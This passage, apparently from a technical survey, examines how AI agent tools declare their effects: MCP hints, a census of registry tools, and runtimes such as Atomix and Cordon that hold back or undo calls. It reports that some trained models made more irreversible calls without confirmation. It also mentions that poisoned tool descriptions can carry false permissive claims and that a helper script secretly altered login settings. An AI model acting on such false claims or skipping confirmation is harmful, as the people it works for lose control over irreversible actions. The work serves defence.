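An "unknown" verdict is more useful if it identifies the call and includes the key, the time of the first attempt and the results of any reads, so that someone can work out whether a retry is still safe. For an unresolved payment, Stripe permits retries with the same key for 24 hours. After that, it tells developers to stop retrying, even with a new key, and to look up the payment, inspect the request log and check the notifications Stripe sends about completed operations. If the outcome is still unclear, they should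 contact support before paying again.

The user may still decide to act without knowing the outcome. A second email to Ana takes her a few seconds to deal with, while a second payment of 400 may take weeks to recover, so it is reasonable to resend the email and hold the payment. Li found no sign that the models distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions themselves. After an unclear error, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone therefore has to set a retry policy for each kind of action, and the verifier should still return "unknown" whatever that policy is.

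## What tools would have to declare about their effects

Whether an agent may retry a payment, swap two calls or hold an email back depends on facts about the tools. The agent can't reliably learn these facts by calling a tool and reading the reply, so somebody has to state them in advance. Some argue that modest declarations are enough to make plans checkable. Kovalenko and Redchych say such declarations take little work, since each tool in EffectWorld needs only an effect label, a flag for idempotence and a footprint pattern, but they wrote all of those tools themselves. Others object that strangers run many of the tools an agent uses, and that these strangers disclose too little about the tools' effects and may make false declarations. Trofimov and Novikov provide the best evidence that too little is disclosed.

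### MCP's four hints

MCP has had a small vocabulary for effects since its revision of March 2025. A server can attach four true-or-false fields, known as *annotations*, to each tool:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may delete or overwrite something.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with things outside a closed system, such as the web.

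The specification itself treats these fields as advisory. A server may omit any of them, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are true.

Even so, true hints would help with the meeting request. F and C only read, so a checker may swap them. U and S both write, and the hints don't include what they write, so a careful checker has to keep every pair that includes U or S in its original order. That leaves two of the six possible orders, F, C, U, S and C, F, U, S. Both have the same outcome whichever call fails, so the hints are good enough for this plan. But the same rule would force an agent to update twenty unrelated calendars one after another.

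The idempotence hint marks a call as safe to repeat, but it doesn't supply an idempotency key. A payment tool that accepts a key can declare this only in its argument list or description. The protocol's November 2025 revision added experimental *tasks*, in which a call returns a handle the agent can use to check whether the call has finished. This resolves some unknown outcomes, but the reply containing the handle can also get lost, and cancelling a task doesn't undo its effects. Trofimov and Novikov's analysis stops at that revision, and the current version dates from July 2026.

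They also compared the annotations with what a runtime (the software that executes an agent's calls) would need in order to rule out each of their eight kinds of failure. The annotations cannot fully express any of these requirements, and can partly express only one, recognising a repeated call. The table lists the missing declarations with the checks they would allow.

| Declaration | Check that depends on it | What the annotations offer |
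|---|---|---|
| Resources a call reads and writes | Proving that two calls may change places | Only "read-only" |
| Which calls commute on a shared resource | Reordering two updates of the same record | Nothing |
| An idempotency key | Retrying without a duplicate | Only "idempotent" |
| A way to ask whether a call took effect | Settling an unknown outcome | Nothing |
| A compensation and what counts as its success | Backing out of an abandoned plan | Nothing |
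| A preview, or a hold that expires | Checking a budget before an effect is final | Nothing |
| Who can see an effect before it is final | Preventing reactions that no undo can reach | Only "open-world" |

A single risk label couldn't replace this list, because the properties vary independently. Adding one to a counter commutes with other additions but isn't idempotent, while deleting a record is idempotent but doesn't commute with updating it. Commutativity is harder to declare than the other properties because it describes a pair of calls. The owner of one scheduling tool can't know which other tools write to the same calendar, so whoever runs the calendar has to declare which changes commute.

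### A census of 98,291 tools

Trofimov and Novikov also measured how publishers use the four hints. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half because those had no remote address and examining them would have meant running their code. They asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools, and 4,838 returned at least one, for a total of 98,291 tools. They did not call any of the tools.

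One publisher accounts for 45.0% of these tools and sets all four hints on each of them, so the totals are weak evidence of what other publishers do.

| Measure | All tools (%) | Without the largest publisher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint set | 74.0 | 52.8 |
| All four hints set | 61.7 | 30.3 |
| No hint set | 26.0 | 47.2 |
| Destructive hint set on a tool that isn't read-only | 12.9 | 11.7 |
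| Declared destructive | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The destructive hint appears on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools also marked read-only, where it adds no information. The most common combination of hints (read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when the largest publisher is excluded. Some publishers do distinguish between their tools, as 76.7% of servers that offer several tools and set any hints use more than one combination.

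A checker that relied on the hints would have no information about the effects of nearly half the tools outside the largest publisher's collection. The census also can't show how many of the hints are true. Some tools may be safer than they appear, for example because they detect duplicates internally, but an agent can't rely on an undeclared safeguard. Servers that were unreachable, or that run only on the user's own machine, may differ from those in the census.

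### What a caller can't guarantee by itself

Some guarantees require the tool's participation, however accurately the tool is described. Trofimov and Novikov derive four such limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later work.

1. **Unknown outcomes.** If a payment tool has no status query, no lasting acknowledgement and no safe way to repeat a call, the agent can't both finish the task after a lost reply and guarantee exactly one payment.
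2. **Conflicts that nobody can undo.** If two agents send contradictory announcements to the same mailing list, no software can later rearrange them into a sensible order. Something has to control access to the list before the messages go out.
3. **Outside reactions.** Since no undo reaches what a supplier did after seeing an offer, the agent can only control who sees it, and when.
4. **Several irreversible effects.** To guarantee that two non-refundable bookings both happen or neither does, the two companies would have to offer a step that prepares a booking and a separate step that commits it.

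Accurate declarations are still useful here because they show which guarantee is unavailable before the first call is made. For example, a checker could flag a plan with two non-refundable bookings if neither company offers a prepare step, and the user could then decide whether to take the risk.

### Filling the gap one tool at a time

Current runtimes get most of the missing facts from *adapters*, code written for each tool. In Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues' system, an adapter lists the resources a call touches, supplies an idempotency key, and assigns the call to an effect class. The main classes are *reversible* (the call runs immediately and is undone if the task fails), *bufferable* (the call runs only when the task commits) and *irreversible* (the call is held until the task commits). The prototype's 20 adapters average about 17 lines of declarations.

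For the meeting request, Atomix would work roughly as follows:

1. It groups the calls into a transaction and gives them logical timestamps, or *epochs*. When F reads the event, Atomix records the event's version number.
2. U is reversible, so it runs at once, and the adapter knows how to restore the old time. S is irreversible, so Atomix holds it back.
3. The software that coordinates the agent *seals* the transaction, after which nobody can add another read or effect.
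4. Atomix waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish. It keeps a counter for each resource $r$, called a *frontier*, and transaction $T$ may commit only if
$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(T).$$
Here $\mathcal{R}(T)$ contains every resource that $T$ read or may change, and $e(T)$ is the latest epoch in $T$. The coordinating software may raise a frontier to $e$ only when every transaction with an earlier epoch that touches the resource has committed or aborted.
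5. It checks that no record the transaction read has changed since. If one has, it aborts the transaction and tries again. Otherwise it releases the email.

When tools declare which resources they touch, agents working on different records don't have to wait for each other. In a simulated shop where four agents changed the same orders, there were 4.9 conflicts per run when an order was locked only during each call. There were none in 100 runs with Atomix, and none with a lock held for the whole workflow. But the workflow lock also delayed agents working on different orders, by an average of 45 milliseconds with four agents and 105 with eight, while Atomix added no delay.

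This coordination doesn't establish conformance. In a test with invalid content, Atomix committed all 22 transactions. It blocked them only after the team added a separate check of what the transactions meant. The coordination also depends on the software that performs it. When that software raised a frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order.

Cordon, by Chen and colleagues, adds a record of where information came from. It gives each tool result a handle and, when a later call uses that result, adds an edge to a *lineage graph*. File changes go into a *shadow* copy of the workspace that the agent can read but nobody outside the task can see, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. A transaction $T$ may commit only under three conditions:

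$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

The transaction must satisfy $C_t$, which combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. The outside effects $E$ must still be pending, and Cordon must be able to reverse the local writes $W$ and deletions $D$.

Before it commits, Cordon writes a manifest of the staged changes and pending effects. If the system crashes during the commit, Cordon compares the manifest with the staged files and finishes the commit if they match or rolls back if they don't. If the crash came while commands were still running, it asks a person to review what happened. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

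Cordon doesn't have to rely on declarations for local commands, because it runs each command in a sandbox and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. In one test, a routine-looking helper script added data to the settings for remote logins. Nothing in the tool call showed this, but Cordon found the change in the sandbox and blocked it. Cordon can't observe a remote calendar this way, so for that tool it relies on a developer's description. When a tool's effects can't be described, Cordon either rejects the call or records that the call went beyond what Cordon can control. A verifier must distinguish these cases, because a call that was only recorded may still have changed something.

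Trofimov and Novikov compared these two runtimes with ACRFence, Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), Shepherd, and CoAgent by Lyu and colleagues. The table summarises their findings for those four systems and reflects stated aims, not proven guarantees.

| System | Coverage | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ACRFence | Duplicated effects, partly | A proposal without an implementation |
| RAC | Leftovers of abandoned tasks, partly | Doesn't hold effects back or prevent duplicates |
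| CoAgent | Conflicts between agents, partly | Can repair a conflict only if the tool has a registered undo |
| Shepherd | Labels each effect by how reversible it is | Logs irreversible effects and gives no guarantee at run time |

None of the six systems can control how outsiders react to an effect. This knowledge also stays inside the runtime that uses it. If one team corrects its adapter for a popular calendar, every other team's adapter keeps the error.

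In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) put more of the description into the tool itself. Each tool declares whether it reads, writes or "commits", where "commit" covers irreversible effects and effects beyond the caller's own area. It also declares which fields form the idempotency key and whether it can preview an action and verify it afterwards. Pan and Hou report using this design for 85 tools in one commercial product. The design would support safer retries and previews, but it has no field for an undo. It also has no field for the resources a call reads and writes, so a checker couldn't use it to prove that two calls can be swapped.

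The design also hides some decisions from the checker. A tool may accept "Ana" instead of an address and look up the contact itself. Under Pan and Hou's rule, the tool asks for clarification only if no candidate scores above a threshold. If two contacts' names match exactly, both could score above it, and the tool would choose the top-ranked one. Unless the preview shows the chosen address, the checker receives only "Ana".

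### Whether models act on the declarations

A declaration could also influence the model directly, but only if the model receives it. Kovalenko and Redchych found that their first trained models never received one, because each tool's description contained only its name, purpose and parameters. These models learned to ask before irreversible actions in the simulated office, but lost much of that habit in the online shop. There, Qwen3-4B's unconfirmed irreversible calls rose from 7 before training to 24 after it, and those of three other small models rose from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39.

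Kovalenko and Redchych concluded that the habit had become attached to the names of the office tools. They trained another version of Qwen3-4B with each tool's effect and idempotence written into its description, and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. In the shop, this version made 50% of its purchases after a confirmation, up from 32%. But its unconfirmed irreversible calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. The untrained model made far fewer, at 7.

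The new version changed both the descriptions and the names, so the test can't separate their effects. A larger model may also follow annotations better. But ordinary code can read the same label, so there is little reason to rely on the model. A program that refused every destructive call without a confirmation would have stopped all 24, as long as the labels were right.

### What a false declaration does to a proof

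A declared footprint doesn't have to be exact. Let $\hat{R}(a)$ and $\hat{W}(a)$ be the resources that call $a$ declares it reads and writes, and $R(a)$ and $W(a)$ the resources it really reads and writes. If

$$R(a) \subseteq \hat{R}(a) \quad\text{and}\quad W(a) \subseteq \hat{W}(a)$$

for every call, then calls whose declared footprints don't conflict have no real conflict either, and the proof that they may change places holds. Declaring too much costs only time. Declaring too little can make the proof's conclusion false.

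Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by putting deliberate errors into their adapters, with 200 trials for each.

| Error in the declaration | Conflicts committed | Irreversible effects leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Too many resources | 0 | 0 |
| Too few resources | 66 | 0 |
| Wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| Missing compensation | 0 | 35 |

Only the missing compensations triggered an alert. Accurate declarations can also fail if two tools use different names for the same resource. In a test with 28 conflicts, comparing the names as plain text missed 12, while converting them to a standard form first missed none. Mohammadi and colleagues could write the conversion rules because they controlled all the adapters, but two developers who publish calendar tools independently have no shared names to convert to.

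A false declaration is hard to notice because every step of the proof still follows from it. Suppose a calendar tool declares that the call U changes only the event, but U also emails every guest. A checker would allow U to be swapped with another call that messages the guests, even though the swap could change the order in which they receive the messages. Running the proof again would give the same result.

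An error in a tool's declaration affects only the pairs of calls that include that tool. In a plan of twelve calls, a tool called once belongs to 11 of the 66 pairs. If the checker records which declarations it used for each pair, it can withdraw the affected approvals when somebody discovers the error.

### Who could vouch for a declaration

A checker needs evidence for claims that give the agent more freedom, such as "read-only", "idempotent" or a short list of resources, because an attacker who can poison a tool's description can set these just as easily. The checker can accept "destructive" or a very broad footprint from anyone, since a false claim there leads at worst to needless questions and delays.

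The tool's owner knows the code best but may also be the attacker. Even honest owners can disagree about what the terms mean. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive, but an owner could reasonably mark an email-sending tool as not destructive because it only adds a message to the mailbox.

Tests can expose some false claims. On a test account, a tester can make a call twice to check idempotence, run two calls in both orders, or compare the records before and after a supposedly read-only call. But a test covers only the records the tester can inspect, and the owner can change the tool afterward. Trofimov and Novikov want declarations to distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones. A test result would fit that scheme if it included the tool's version and the date.

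A platform that hosts tools could run such tests once for all users. If the tools also ran on its machines, it could monitor what they write, as Cordon does with local commands. About half the servers in the MCP registry have no remote address and run from an installed package, so a user's own software could monitor many of those too. However, many of these servers probably pass the call on to a remote service, where neither the platform nor the user can observe what changes.

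If nobody has vouched for a tool, a checker can assume that it may write to anything, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that no one can undo its effects. The plan will then run more slowly and the user will have to answer more questions, but no proof will rely on an unverified declaration about the tool.
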